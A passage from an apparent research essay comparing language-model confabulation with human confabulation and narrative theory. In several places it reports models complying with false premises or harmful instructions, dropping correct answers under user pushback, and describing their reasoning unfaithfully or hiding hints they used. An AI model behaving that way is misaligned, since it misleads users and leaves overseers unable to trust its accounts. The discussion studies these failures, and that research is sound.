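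Amplifying the neurons generally made models more compliant. The models more often accepted false premises, gave up correct answers when a user objected, and followed harmful instructions. In one example, a model invented details about a cat's feathers because the question assumed that cats have them. Gao and colleagues conclude that the neurons reflect a tendency to give users what they ask for, even when the answer is false. That tendency is closer to the guessing account than to a narrative impulse, since a compliant model can satisfy a user with just a date as well as with a story.

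These neurons may be less special than they first seemed. Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, 2026) later repeated the search in two small models and again found neurons that predicted errors. But 19 of the 22 neurons selected in one model were closely correlated with neurons the method hadn't selected, so a different set might have worked as well. Switching off nine of the selected neurons lowered that model's accuracy on trivia questions from 49.6% to 47.2%, while switching off random neurons lowered it to 48.2%. Hallucinations may still have dropped, because refusals counted as wrong answers.

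Liu and colleagues avoid part of this problem by keeping every component above their threshold instead of a few representatives. Nobody seems to have checked how often the story-related features and the hallucination neurons become active on the same false answers. If they usually did, the storytelling view would gain some support, but if they became active on different ones, it would be hard to argue that storytelling is the main source of falsehood.

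### The experiment still needed

The models in the main study are small, and Liu and colleagues ran the hallucination benchmarks on only two of them. Neither had the later training that turns a pretrained model into an assistant. In Claude, a familiar name turned off a default refusal. A model without assistant training may have no such refusal, so its falsehoods could arise differently from a chatbot's. The results also apply to each set of components as a whole and depend on a somewhat arbitrary cutoff of 0.5.

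A better experiment would suppress the story-related features of a current open-weight chatbot and run the fact-checking test proposed earlier. Researchers would compare the results with those from suppressing other features whose removal does equal damage to non-narrative text. They would probably need to turn the features down gradually, because strong suppression could leave the model only repeating itself, and it would then make few false claims. They should also count refusals separately.

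They should again supply the missing fact in a random half of the runs. If the storytelling view is right, suppressing the features should reduce false claims mainly when the model lacks the fact. If the model still invented reasons for the keeper's departure with the features suppressed, but gave them in dry prose, its story-related parts would affect the form of its falsehoods without causing them.

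Researchers could also test Sui and colleagues' warning about what developers might lose. They would train the chatbot to admit when it doesn't know something, then check whether its story-related features still work and whether it can still write a good story on request.

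## How closely model confabulation resembles human confabulation

Sui and colleagues argue that models confabulate much as people do, and that people confabulate by telling stories. Researchers have studied human confabulation for more than a century, both in patients with damaged memories and in healthy people who give wrong reasons for what they did. Some of what they have found looks like storytelling, but much of it consists of short, ordinary answers that are wrong.

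### Patients who remember things that did not happen

*A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness* (Dalla Barba and La Corte, 2015) compares two patients whom a doctor asked how their illness had begun. One, a 67-year-old woman with Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder often linked to alcoholism and malnutrition, said that she'd had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor. The other, a 33-year-old woman with meningitis, correctly said that she woke with a strong headache, started vomiting and couldn't keep her eyes open. Both answers are plausible to someone who doesn't know the patients' ages or diagnoses.

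The sore throat is a provoked confabulation, which *Confabulations in Cases of Dementia* defines as one that answers a direct question. Spontaneous confabulations have no external prompt, and some patients act on them. *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* (Schnider, 2013) describes a retired psychiatrist who was in hospital after an aneurysm burst in her brain. She kept walking out of therapy sessions because she believed she worked at the hospital and had patients to see.

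In studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, less than 5% of confabulations were bizarre or implausible. In most cases, the patient mistook a habit or repeated event for a specific occasion, or expected an old routine to continue, like the retired patients who say they are going to work tomorrow. This is closer to the imitation account than to the storytelling view, because the patient fills in a missing detail with a familiar pattern.

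Researchers disagree about what causes human confabulation, and *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering* lists several candidates, including failed monitoring. People usually check what they retrieve from memory and reject what can't be right, so a patient whose checking has failed may accept whatever comes to mind.

Schnider proposes that the failure comes earlier, in a filter that normally marks a memory as irrelevant to the present before the person recognises what it is. In his test, people look at a long series of pictures and say when one repeats. They then repeat the task with the same pictures. Every picture now looks familiar, so they have to sense whether they have already seen it in the current round. Healthy people find this easy, and amnesic patients who don't confabulate do no worse in the second round than in the first. Patients who confuse past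 and present make far more false identifications in the second round, and their confabulations stop when their performance recovers. On this account, the psychiatrist had a real memory of having patients to see but couldn't sense that it no longer applied.

Other explanations appeal to motives, such as avoiding embarrassment or keeping a coherent sense of self. If patients simply filled gaps, they should also invent answers to questions to which most people would reply "I don't know". Dalla Barba and La Corte use such questions to argue against the gap-filling explanation.

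Only the explanations based on motives resemble the "narrative impulse" in Sui and colleagues' definition. If a check or filter has failed, a patient can confabulate without any urge to tell stories, because a memory gets through when it shouldn't.

### Reasons for choices people did not make

Surgeons have treated severe epilepsy by cutting the main bundle of nerves between the two halves of the brain. Afterwards, each hemisphere receives visual information from only one side of the visual field, and in most patients only the left hemisphere controls speech. In *The Split Brain Revisited* (Scientific American, 1998), the neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes showing a snow scene to one such patient's right hemisphere and a chicken's foot to the left. When picking matching pictures, the patient pointed to a shovel with the left hand, which the right hemisphere controls, and to a chicken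 with the right hand. When the researchers asked about the shovel, the patient said it was for cleaning out a chicken shed. The speaking hemisphere had no information about the snow, so the patient's explanation was based on the chicken instead.

Gazzaniga attributes this to an "interpreter" in the left hemisphere and calls it a "creative, narrative talent", which is about as close as brain research comes to Sui and colleagues' impulse. Another experiment suggests that looking for meaning can make people less accurate. A light appears at the top of a screen 80% of the time, in random order, and people guess where it will appear next. They would be right 80% of the time if they always guessed "top". Instead they look for a pattern and are right only 68% of the time, which is what one would expect from someone who guesses "top" on 80% of trials:

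0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68

Responses from the right hemisphere alone reach 80%. The guessing account describes something different, since a model that has learned to maximise its score should always choose "top". However, there are few split-brain patients, and they vary widely. Gazzaniga warns against generalising even from one person to another, because his first three patients turned out to have unusually good language in the right hemisphere.

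Healthy people also explain choices without knowing what caused them. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reports a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They preferred the right-most pair to the left-most by almost four to one. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

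Nisbett and Wilson think people answer such questions by working out what would plausibly cause a choice like theirs, rather than by observing their own thoughts. Their best evidence comes from a study in which 152 students read an extract from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run*, some with two descriptive passages removed. The passages made no detectable difference to the extract's emotional impact. Most students who had read the passages said they increased the impact, and students who hadn't read them predicted almost exactly the same effect. Both groups seem to have relied on the same general theory of what moves readers.

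The stocking study is open to other interpretations. In *Stranger than Fiction* (2017), the philosopher Bortolotti points out that the right-hand pair's position might have made it look brighter, in which case "it was the brightest" would be a true account of the choice. Shoppers might also have taken "why?" as a request to justify the choice. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that researchers have blamed introspection for missing the causes of a decision, when introspection is properly about the process of deciding.

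Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided some of this uncertainty with a card trick. They showed 120 people 15 pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which face in each pair was more attractive. For three of the pairs, the experimenter secretly handed over the rejected face and asked why the person had chosen it. People noticed the swap immediately in 13% of 354 trials, and in at most 26% when later reports were included. Some of the reasons people gave could apply only to the face they had rejected, while others fitted only their original choice, such as a smile when the face in front of them was solemn. Raters judged the reasons for swapped faces to be as confident, detailed and emotional as the reasons for real choices.

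### Short answers and long accounts

Few of these answers would count as stories on the three scales of narrativity, although Bortolotti notes that "confabulation" comes from *fabula*, the Latin for "story". The reasons for the swapped faces averaged 38 characters, about as long as "She looked kinder than the other woman". The reasons for choosing the stockings or the shovel are similar. They might score a point or two for agency, but they recount no events and describe no world, so what Gazzaniga calls a "narrative talent" is, in this experiment, an ability to give reasons.

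People do sometimes go further. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1931 experiment in which people had to tie together two hanging cords that were too far apart to reach at once. When they got stuck, the experimenter casually set one cord swinging, and most of them soon thought of making a pendulum. Fewer than a third mentioned the hint, even after persistent questioning. One participant, a psychology professor, said the idea came from thinking of swinging across a river and picturing monkeys in trees.

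The longest accounts come from people with dementia. *False Memory in Alzheimer's Disease* describes a patient who says she spent the weekend at a friend's house when she was actually in hospital. Örulv and Hydén (2006) studied spontaneous confabulation among people living in dementia care, and treated it as a way of making sense of a situation and maintaining an identity in conversation. *Making sense of the stories that people with Alzheimer's tell* finds that one woman's confabulations followed the norms of narrative and helped her take part in conversation. These accounts fit the storytelling view much better than the stocking example does. But such studies focus on extended talk, so they can't show how common storytelling is among confabulations in general.

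Confabulations may also grow as a person speaks. *Projection of Meaning in Fronto-Temporal Dementia* reports on two people with severe dementia who often gave a correct answer promptly and then added confabulated details. Their wrong answers tended to start with vague general information and develop into confabulation. In Bortolotti's example, Henry, who has frontal brain damage, says he has been married for four months, when it has been 30 years. Asked how he can already have four children, he says they were adopted. A language model can elaborate on an early mistake in much the same way, as in the "snowball" effect that Kim and colleagues mention. In both cases, the first error can be a bare fact, and the story comes from the need to stay consistent with it.

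In experiments published in 1932, the psychologist Frederic Bartlett had English readers retell a Native American tale, "The War of the Ghosts", several times over long intervals. Their versions became shorter and more conventional. The readers dropped unfamiliar details, turned canoes into boats, and added reasons for events that had seemed unconnected. This supports Sui and colleagues' claim that people look for coherence. But Bartlett gave his readers a story to begin with, so his experiments can't show that people turn other kinds of information into stories.

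Attali, Dalla Barba and colleagues ran a more revealing version in 2009 with 20 Alzheimer's patients. The patients heard unfamiliar stories, well-known fairy tales and altered fairy tales, such as one in which the wolf doesn't eat Little Red Riding Hood. They confabulated most when retelling the altered tales. The familiar version seems to have displaced the one they had just heard. An impulse to complete a story should also have produced plenty of invention in the unfamiliar ones, where the patients had just as much to fill in. The closest equivalent in models is probably the misconceptions in *TruthfulQA*, where a model repeats a common claim instead of giving the correct answer.

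### Five points of comparison

| | Patients with memory disorders | Healthy people explaining a choice | Language models |
|---|---|---|---|
| What triggers the error | A question, or nothing obvious | A question about reasons | A prompt that calls for an answer |
| Is there a gap in memory? | Usually, though a real memory may surface at the wrong time | No, the cause was never open to view | Sometimes, but the model may also fail to use a fact it has |
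| Does the speaker believe it? | Yes, sometimes enough to act on it | Apparently | Unclear |
| Can the speaker check it? | Poorly | Rarely by introspection | Partly, but the check often fails to stop the answer |
| What purpose does it serve? | Disputed, possibly identity and social contact | Possibly a sense of acting for good reasons | None shown beyond giving a likely or rewarded answer |

Models most resemble patients who confabulate when asked a question. They have no obvious counterpart to the psychiatrist who leaves the room to see patients, because a model produces text only when something starts it. But a long reply can still contain inventions that nobody asked for, somewhat like the details that patients with frontotemporal dementia add.

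Gaps in memory seem to affect models and patients differently. The models that Nguyen and colleagues tested often tended to answer questions that had no answer. If Dalla Barba and La Corte are right that a gap isn't enough to make patients confabulate, then "filling gaps" describes confabulation in some models better than in patients.

People and models differ more in belief. According to *Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury*, people who confabulate feel strongly that they are right and resist correction. A model that names one target for a drug on one run and a different target on the next shows neither trait. The errors that Kim and colleagues call confabulations are more like beliefs because they persist through every rewording. Even so, a stable answer could come from a strong statistical association, without any conviction.

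Of the explanations for human confabulation, the monitoring explanation probably fits models best. When the models in the *Nature* paper answered twice and declined if the answers disagreed, they made far fewer errors. In the Commit-Abstain experiments, models often answered despite internal signals that information was missing. A patient whose checking has failed is in a roughly similar position, because something plausible comes to mind and nothing is strong enough to stop it. But this similarity is about failed checking, and it would hold even if neither the patient nor the model tended to tell stories.

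### When models explain themselves

Models' accounts of their own reasoning are closer to the confabulation of healthy people. In 2025, researchers found that Claude described carrying the 1 when it had added two numbers in a different way. Nisbett and Wilson's theory fits this very well. Claude had learned how people usually explain a sum and gave that explanation, much as the shoppers gave the usual reasons for liking a pair of stockings.

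Claude's mistake is in one respect clearer than the shoppers', because Claude gave a false description of the process itself. The position of the stockings was an outside influence on the decision, so a shopper could have missed it and still described the process of deciding accurately.

The same pattern appears with outside influences. *Agentic Large Language Models*, a survey from October 2026, describes experiments in which researchers biased a prompt towards a particular answer. The models generally rationalised their choice without mentioning the bias. When researchers planted hints about the answer, the models used them but mentioned them in only a minority of their reasoning traces, the written steps that lead up to an answer. The survey itself makes the comparison with Nisbett and Wilson.

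Explanations can also be right when actions fail. *Coherent Without Grounding, Grounded Without Success* (Chacón Sartori, 2026) tested models on two technical tasks: making compiled programs run better and choosing settings for training other models. An explanation counted as grounded if the cause it gave matched the measured changes. Where the models could observe little of what determined the results, the rate of successful actions was 31 percentage points higher than the rate of grounded explanations. Where they could observe more, the rate of grounded explanations was 30 points higher. The combined swing of 61 points has a wide 95% interval, from 33 to 91, and comes from only two tasks. The explanations were equally coherent in both cases, so readers could not have used coherence to detect either mismatch.

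*A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) argues that people and models can both give reasons based on the subject matter, such as why a chess move was good, but that neither can observe the mechanism that produced the answer. That may be true of much everyday explanation. Whether it is true in general depends on whether speakers ever know more about themselves than an outsider could work out, which the *Rabbit, Run* study tested in people.

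Similar tests on models have had mixed results. *Identifying Introspection From the Inside* (2026) cites work in which models trained to predict their own behaviour did better than other models trained to predict it, which suggests that models have some private information about themselves. But the survey describes a study of judgements about language, such as whether a sentence is grammatical, in which a model's stated judgements matched its own internal probabilities no better than they matched those of other models.

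*Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) compares what models report about their internal states with the states themselves. In one method, concept injection, researchers add the activity pattern for a known concept to a model and ask whether it notices anything. The models sometimes answered questions about their internal states correctly, but it is unclear how far this extends to ordinary use.

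Training can improve models' introspection. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, models made good decisions long before they could report accurately how they made them, and the accurate reports then appeared quite suddenly. *Introspective Coupling* (2026) found that a model trained to explain itself could keep up with changes in its behaviour, even though the explanations it learned from stayed the same. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) concludes that some failures of introspection may come from how developers currently train and question models, and need not be permanent. This differs from the human case, where shoppers who read about position effects in a psychology book gain a better theory of their choices but no new access to the causes.

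Imitation can explain all of this, even Claude's account of carrying the 1, so none of it requires a narrative impulse. A better test would be to ask a model how it did a calculation that has no standard explanation. If it still invented an orderly sequence of steps, imitation would be a less complete explanation.

### Whether confabulating does any good

Bortolotti makes the most careful case that confabulation can be good for people. She accepts that a confabulated explanation is poorly grounded, because it doesn't rest on the real causes, and that it often commits the speaker to further false beliefs. For example, someone who says they chose a pair of stockings for its brightness also believes that it was brighter than the other three pairs, when all four were identical.

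But the accurate explanation is rarely available. People don't know that position influenced them, and they don't realize they are missing anything, so the realistic alternative is to have no explanation at all. Bortolotti argues that giving a reason helps people see themselves as competent and fairly consistent. People who see themselves this way tend to persist with their goals, including learning. A stated reason also gives others something to question. If a manager rejects Arya because of unconscious bias but says that another candidate, Tim, had more experience, a colleague can check that claim against their CVs.

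The argument is stronger for patients. Someone with dementia who says that she was at the office this morning may feel less helpless and keep talking to people. But confabulation also threatens the shared world that people in a conversation normally take for granted, as Lindholm (2015) points out in *Parallel realities*.

Very little of this applies to models, because most of the benefits go to the speaker. No experiment described here shows that a chatbot has a sense of competence to protect, or that it does better work after inventing a reason than after admitting ignorance. Researchers could easily test the second possibility by having a model give a false explanation in half of the runs and say "I don't know" in the other half, then comparing its performance on the next task.

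The condition that the truth is unavailable also often fails. A user who asks for a date or a reference could usually look it up, and the models that Kim and colleagues tested could often produce the right answer when the wording or settings were changed. The condition holds better for models' explanations of themselves, since ordinary users can't inspect a network's internal activity.

Of the benefits of human confabulation, feedback is the most likely to apply to language models too. A specific wrong answer gives a knowledgeable user something to correct, although the correction usually lasts only for that conversation unless developers later train on it. Bortolotti also concedes that "I don't know" can invite just as much discussion, provided listeners take it to mean that an answer exists but the speaker doesn't know it. Most people would probably take a chatbot's "I don't know" that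 way.

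## What story-like errors can reveal about human storytelling

Much human confabulation consists of short wrong answers, so confabulation is limited evidence that people are storytellers by nature. Sui and colleagues take that idea mainly from the psychologist Jerome Bruner, the communication scholar Walter Fisher and the narrative theorist David Herman. All three think stories play a large part in human thinking, but they disagree about how large.

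### Three versions of the claim

In *The Narrative Construction of Reality*, Bruner (1991) complains that psychologists had studied children as little scientists and largely ignored how they come to understand other people. He argues that people organise their experience and memory of human affairs mainly as narrative, which for him includes excuses, myths and reasons for acting. He says a narrative only has to seem true to life, whereas tests can weed out a false scientific claim.

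Two of the ten features of stories that Bruner lists are especially relevant to language models: a story explains what people do by their beliefs and desires, and it needs a breach, or departure from what normally happens. Bruner calls an account of an ordinary restaurant meal "pointless" rather than storylike. The standard sequences of events, or scripts, that Schank and Abelson stored in computers are only the background to a story. This is awkward for Sui and colleagues, who cite those scripts in support of their view. A model that fills a gap with whatever usually happens is following a script, which by Bruner's standard isn't yet a story.

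Bruner gives an example from his own life. While writing an intellectual autobiography, he looked up what was in the news when he published his first scientific paper, on sexual maturity in female rats, and found that it had come out at about the time of the Munich agreement with Hitler. He had vaguely remembered the episode as a 19-year-old's first discovery, but now it became an ironic tale of a young Nero fiddling with rats while Rome burned. He could "scarcely resist" connecting the two facts, although both were true and he had no gap to fill. That looks more like a narrative impulse than most of the confabulations in the previous section do.

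Fisher went further in 1984 and called humans *homo narrans*, the storytelling species. He held that people judge any message as a story, by testing its coherence and fidelity. A story is coherent if it avoids contradicting itself, fits other accounts of the same matter and has characters who behave consistently. It has fidelity if it agrees with stories that people already accept from their own lives. The story of the lighthouse keeper's sick wife would easily pass the fidelity test, and probably the coherence test too, unless the reader had another account of his departure. *Bourdieuian Criticism Of The Narrative Paradigm* (2002) points out that Fisher thought these tests came naturally to "all normal persons".

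*Narrative Rationality and the Logic of Good Reasons* explains, however, that Fisher saw narrative as a way of understanding all communication, including scientific papers and sets of instructions, rather than as a kind of text. A story classifier can't test this claim, because in his view the truthful replies in a hallucination benchmark would be narrative too. Fisher does write of a "narrative impulse", but he says people acquire it through socialization.

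Herman (2011), in *Cognitive Narratology*, makes the most cautious claim, treating narrative as one tool for thinking among others, such as deductive arguments and graphs. He asks which subjects narrative suits best, and one possibility is what an experience feels like. He describes cognitive narratology as a loose set of approaches and notes that sceptics accuse it of borrowing haphazardly from other disciplines.

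Only Fisher's version applies when a model gives a wrong birthday, and it applies equally well when the birthday is right. Bruner's and Herman's versions fit the narrower idea that models use narrative to guess about people and their reasons.

### Strawson's attack

The best-known attack on such views is the philosopher Galen Strawson's *Against Narrativity* (2004). Strawson rejects both the descriptive claim that people ordinarily experience their lives as a story or a collection of stories, and the ethical claim that they need to do so to live well or be fully a person. Someone can accept either claim without the other. Sartre, for example, thought that people do turn their lives into stories, but that this is a kind of bad faith.

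Strawson argues against the descriptive claim on the grounds that people differ. Diachronic people naturally think of the self as something that was there in the distant past and will be there in the distant future. Episodic people don't, although they know they are the same human being throughout. Strawson says he is fairly Episodic. He remembers falling out of a boat and seeing the water rush up at him, but he has no sense that it happened to the self now remembering it. Poor memory doesn't explain the Episodic outlook, since the novelist John Updike had a powerful memory and still reported a persistent feeling that he was just beginning.

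Even a Diachronic person need not see life as a story. Strawson distinguishes three further tendencies:

- **Form-finding:** looking for unity or a pattern in one's life.
- **Story-telling:** fitting one's life to a recognised kind of story, which need not involve making anything up.
- **Revision:** changing the facts without realising it.

Story-telling is one kind of form-finding, but otherwise a person can have any of these tendencies without the others. Strawson thinks some normal people, including himself, have none of them, though he admits that people who revise their past can't tell that they are doing it.

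Strawson rejects the ethical claim, arguing that telling one's own story usually worsens self-understanding. Each retelling smooths and alters the past, so people who constantly recount their lives get further from the truth. People can also mature without a life story, just as musicians improve through practice sessions they don't remember. Montaigne had a terrible memory, by his own account, but was famous for his gift for friendship. Strawson suspects that the narrative view is popular because the people who write about it tend to be narrative types and assume that everyone else is too.

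Battersby (2006), in *Narrativity, Self, and Self-Representation*, called Strawson's essay a groundbreaking attack on what had become virtually the standard view. Hyvärinen, in *‘Against Narrativity’ Reconsidered*, agrees that many claims about narrative and the self are overstated, and has no trouble identifying with the Episodic person. Lukić (2024), however, concludes that Strawson limits the narrative view of identity without offering a valid alternative.

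Strawson also considers the reply that everyone has a life story, but some people have it unconsciously. He thinks this is false and calls the disagreement a stand-off. The reply protects the descriptive claim only by making it very hard to test. Strawson's own evidence is mostly introspection, remarks by famous writers and his impressions of people he knows, so it can't show how common Episodic people are.

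Sui and colleagues cite Bruner, Oliver Sacks, Daniel Dennett and Charles Taylor, all of whom Strawson criticises, but they don't cite Strawson. His essay is about how people experience their own lives, so it doesn't refute Sui and colleagues' paper. Someone can be Episodic and still invent stories about other people. Strawson describes the novelist Iris Murdoch as both strongly Episodic and a natural storyteller.

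But Strawson's distinction between form-finding and story-telling weakens their argument. When readers assume that two neighbouring sentences are connected, they are looking for form, and the connection they find may be a rule or a cause rather than a story. Strawson does allow for something close to confabulation as Sui and colleagues define it. A forgetful person who looks for form may make a coherent story out of limited material without wanting to look good, and he suggests that confabulation in Korsakoff's syndrome may be an extreme case. But he presents this as something some people do, not as human nature.

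### From models to minds

Sui and colleagues take the human tendency as given and don't use models as evidence about people. But they do suggest that hallucinations may make models "more like us than we would like to admit", and a reader could easily run the argument in the other direction:

1. When models lack facts, they write falsehoods that are more story-like than their true statements.
2. They learned this habit from human writing.
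3. Human writing has this feature because of how people think.
4. Therefore, people tend to think in stories when they lack facts.

The 2024 measurements give the first premise little support because very few of the falsehoods were models' own mistakes. The second premise may also be false, because a model can exaggerate patterns it learned, as GPT-2 did with hallucination, or acquire new ones in later training.

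The third premise is the weakest, because people don't write down a fair sample of their thoughts. If Bruner is right that a story needs a breach, uneventful experience mostly goes unrecorded. A lighthouse keeper who worked about 2,500 nights would probably write to his grandchildren about the night of the shipwreck. A model trained on his letters would learn what he thought worth telling, which may have little to do with how he usually thought. Strawson's account suggests a further bias. Some people recount their day enthusiastically, while others rarely do and are clumsy at it. The first group probably writes far more of the personal stories online, so models could learn their habits even if most people were nothing like them.

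Bruner might object to this separation of writing from thought. He says it is pointless to ask whether thought or the form of discourse is more basic, because each shapes the other. If so, text is better evidence about thought than the lighthouse example suggests. But Bruner also describes narrative as a convention that cultures pass on, and a model could learn a convention from text without thinking as people do.

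Models can also match people's behaviour while working differently. *LLM and Human Modes of Representation* (Lappin, 2026) describes experiments by Jang and colleagues in which people and models rated how natural sentences sounded. Without pictures, the ratings agreed closely (correlation up to 0.89). When a picture came before the sentence, the models' ratings moved towards the middle of the scale, while people's barely did. Jang and colleagues suggest that people filter out the picture, whereas models keep it as part of the context.

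Models also differ from people in memory. Lappin cites Oh and Linzen's argument that models surpass people on most linguistic tasks because they have perfect access to a large amount of preceding text. If people tell stories partly because stories make events easier to remember, stories are less useful to a model that has the whole conversation available. The same story-like answer could then have different causes in a person and a model.

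A rough calculation shows how little the models' errors might reveal. Suppose someone gives even odds that people have a dedicated tendency to narrate. Suppose also that models would make story-like errors with 90% probability if people had this tendency, and with 80% probability if they didn't, because the training text would contain plenty of stories either way. After observing such errors, the person should believe in the tendency with this probability:

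(0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.8) ≈ 53%

The figures are invented, but the result will be similar whenever imitation predicts the errors almost as well as a human narrative tendency does.

### Retelling and inventing stories

Comparing people and models directly is more informative than studying the errors alone. In a retelling chain, one person reads a text and retells it, the next person retells that version, and so on. Researchers then check which details survive. Acerbi and Stubbersfield (2023) adapted the method for an early version of ChatGPT, using material from earlier studies of people. Like people, the model favoured content that was negative, social, threatening, consistent with gender stereotypes or biologically counterintuitive.

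Acerbi and Stubbersfield gave an early demonstration that a model could reproduce human biases in retelling. They concluded that the content these biases favor was probably widespread in the training data. They did not conclude that the model shared the human motives behind the biases. Their experiments measured which content survived retelling and did not test whether the model turned other kinds of information into stories.

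Ilinykh and colleagues (2026), whose results Lappin reports, compared stories that people and five models wrote for the same sequences of film images. They measured five aspects of coherence, including how long characters stay in the story and how the topic changes. People scored higher on all of them except how closely references to characters matched the images. On a combined score, people averaged 0.50 and the best models 0.45. With a longer prompt that drew attention to each image, the gap narrowed to 0.48 against 0.46. The lead is small, and the comparison began with only 60 human stories.

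The difference in predictability was much larger. Ilinykh and colleagues measured perplexity, which is higher when a language model finds a text harder to predict. A perplexity of 10 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had ten equally likely tokens to choose from. These are the figures for the shorter prompt:

| Model measuring the perplexity | Human stories | Range for the models' stories |
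|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 13.6 | 3.1 to 4.3 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 26.0 | 1.8 to 18.0 |
| InternVL3 | 11.4 | 2.4 to 5.9 |

Lappin thinks the results may support the intuition that human discourse is more original and reflects deeper understanding. They also fit Bruner's idea of a breach, since a good story should depart from the usual script and still be coherent. But perplexity doesn't distinguish a surprising plot from unusual wording or a spelling mistake. Ordinary human text from the internet had a perplexity of 14.2 under Qwen3-VL, close to the 13.6 for human stories. So the gap may reflect a general difference between human and model writing that has little to do with storytelling.

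More capable models have appeared since, and they may write less predictable stories. But the models tested had the same images and instructions as the people and wrote a recognisably different kind of story, which is a reason not to treat a model's stories as a stand-in for people's.

### Three possible conclusions

The most modest conclusion is that stories are common in human text. Researchers can establish this without looking at any model's errors. For example, they could use the DOLMA study's tools to count stories in a random sample of text.

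A stronger conclusion is that stories are an efficient way to fill gaps. To test this, researchers could give people fragments of an event, ask half of them to connect the fragments in a story and the other half to list the most likely missing facts, then compare the groups' accuracy and speed, and their memory a week later. Efficiency depends partly on the task, so if systems with very different memories arrived at stories independently, that would suggest that the task itself favours stories. Current models haven't done so independently, because they have read a vast number of stories. The archive experiment by Sui and colleagues isn't encouraging either, since asking models to confabulate had mixed results.

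The most ambitious conclusion is that people have a dedicated tendency to narrate, beyond a general search for patterns and the conventions they learn from others. Evidence for this has to come from people. If the tendency exists, they should prefer a story even when a list or a rule is just as accurate and easy to use. Children should show the tendency before they could have learned it from the stories around them, and brain damage might impair it while sparing other kinds of pattern-finding. Bruner says that children understand narrative very early, which is some support, but they may have learned this from the stories they hear from a very early age.

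Evolutionary theories don't settle the matter. Herman describes Easterlin's hypothesis that narrative thinking arose because it helped people interpret events and act on them, which would support a dedicated tendency towards narrative. Boyd instead links fiction to an evolved disposition to play, which is much broader than storytelling. If Strawson is right about individual differences, the conclusion may also apply only to some people.

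### Changing the share of stories in training

Researchers could test part of the inference by training models on different amounts of narrative. *Characterizing Narrative Content in Web-scale LLM Pretraining Data* warns that using less text from story-rich sources, such as books or Reddit, might disproportionately reduce a model's exposure to narrative. It also describes RegMix, which trains small models on many mixtures of text to predict how other mixtures will perform. Researchers have used RegMix to improve scores on standard benchmarks, and could use a similar approach to study story-like errors.

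Researchers might train several small models from scratch, with story-like passages making up 2%, 20% or 40% of the text. It would be better to select individual passages than whole sources, which mix story-like passages with other text. Removing stories would also remove facts about people and their motives, so the low-story mixtures should include plain reports of the same facts. The researchers would then ask the models about people whose motives appeared in the training text and others whose motives did not, and measure how story-like the answers were.

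If raising the share of stories in the training data made true and false answers more story-like by the same amount, imitation would be the best explanation. If false answers stayed more story-like than true ones even when stories made up only 2% of the data, with length and the number of claims held constant, missing information would seem to favour stories in its own right. That would support the view that stories are an efficient way to fill gaps. It wouldn't show that people have a dedicated tendency to narrate, and even 2% of a large collection might be enough for a model to learn the habit.

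A variation could test the third premise by training one model on published writing and another on transcripts of everyday conversation, with similar topics and amounts of text. If only the model trained on published writing made story-like errors, the habit would probably come from what people choose to publish. If both did, the habit would extend at least to conversation. But conversation is selective too, since people leave most of their thoughts unsaid.

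## Whether story form makes false content more believable

Story-like errors could affect what people believe even if they reveal little about how people think. Sui and colleagues call it "widely validated" that compelling narratives persuade better than structured arguments. They mention this to explain why narrative is useful, but if it is true, an invented story about the lighthouse keeper's sick wife should also mislead more readers than an invented date.

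The evidence on whether story form makes false content more believable is mixed. A story's influence fades more slowly than a statistic's, and claims that a plot depends on seem to gain some credibility. But in the largest experiments with chatbots, filling a conversation with factual claims changed people's opinions more than telling stories did.

### More detail, less probability

Suppose a chatbot says that the keeper left because his wife fell ill. It then adds that she fell ill in winter, that the nearest doctor lived inland, and that the couple moved to the doctor's town. If each of the three added details has an 80% chance of being true, given that everything before it is true, then:

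P(whole account) = P(wife's illness) × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 ≈ 0.51 × P(wife's illness)

The whole account is only about half as probable as the bare claim. If the bare claim has a 50% chance of being true, the account has about a 26% chance. Under the conjunction rule, adding a detail, even a fitting one, can't raise the probability, because two things can't both be true more often than either one is.

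People often judge two claims together to be more probable than one of them alone. In 1983 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman called Linda, who was outspoken and had cared deeply about discrimination as a student. They asked 142 students whether it was more probable that Linda was a bank teller, or that she was a bank teller and active in the feminist movement. The second can't be more probable, because every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller, but 85% chose it.

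Some of those students may have read "bank teller" as "bank teller who isn't a feminist". That reading can't explain another of Tversky and Kahneman's results, in which separate groups each judged only one event. One group estimated the chance of a flood somewhere in North America that would drown more than 1,000 people. The other estimated the chance of an earthquake in California causing such a flood. The second group's estimate was higher, although the first event includes the second. The earthquake helps people imagine how the flood could happen, much as the sick wife gives the keeper a reason to go.

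Readers also have a sensible reason to be impressed by detail, because a witness who knows what happened can usually supply it and one who is guessing often can't. Detail is less reliable evidence when the account comes from a language model, which can write a detailed account with or without the facts.

### Absorbed readers find fewer faults

People who disagree with an argument tend to think of objections as they read. Green and Brock (2000), in *The Role of Transportation in the Persuasiveness of Public Narratives*, proposed that readers think of fewer objections when a story absorbs them, because the events occupy their attention, feelings and mental images. Green and Brock call this state transportation.

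In one of their experiments, 69 students read "Murder at the Mall", a nine-page story in which a psychiatric patient stabs a little girl to death. They rated how absorbed they had been on a 15-item questionnaire and later went back through the text to circle "false notes", meaning anything that contradicted a fact or didn't make sense. The more absorbed half circled 4.13 passages on average, while the less absorbed half circled 10.52. Across the experiments, absorbed readers also tended to hold beliefs that fitted the story, such as that violence is common. It generally made no difference whether the researchers presented the story as journalism or fiction.

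The gap in false notes is large, but everyone had read the same story, so the gap is between readers, not formats. Finding a story realistic could also cause absorption, rather than result from it. Green's later study of 152 students, *Transportation Into Narrative Worlds*, found that absorption and perceived realism rose together. Another experiment by Green and Brock gives better evidence of cause. When they used reading instructions to reduce absorption in a different story, beliefs that fitted the story weakened too.

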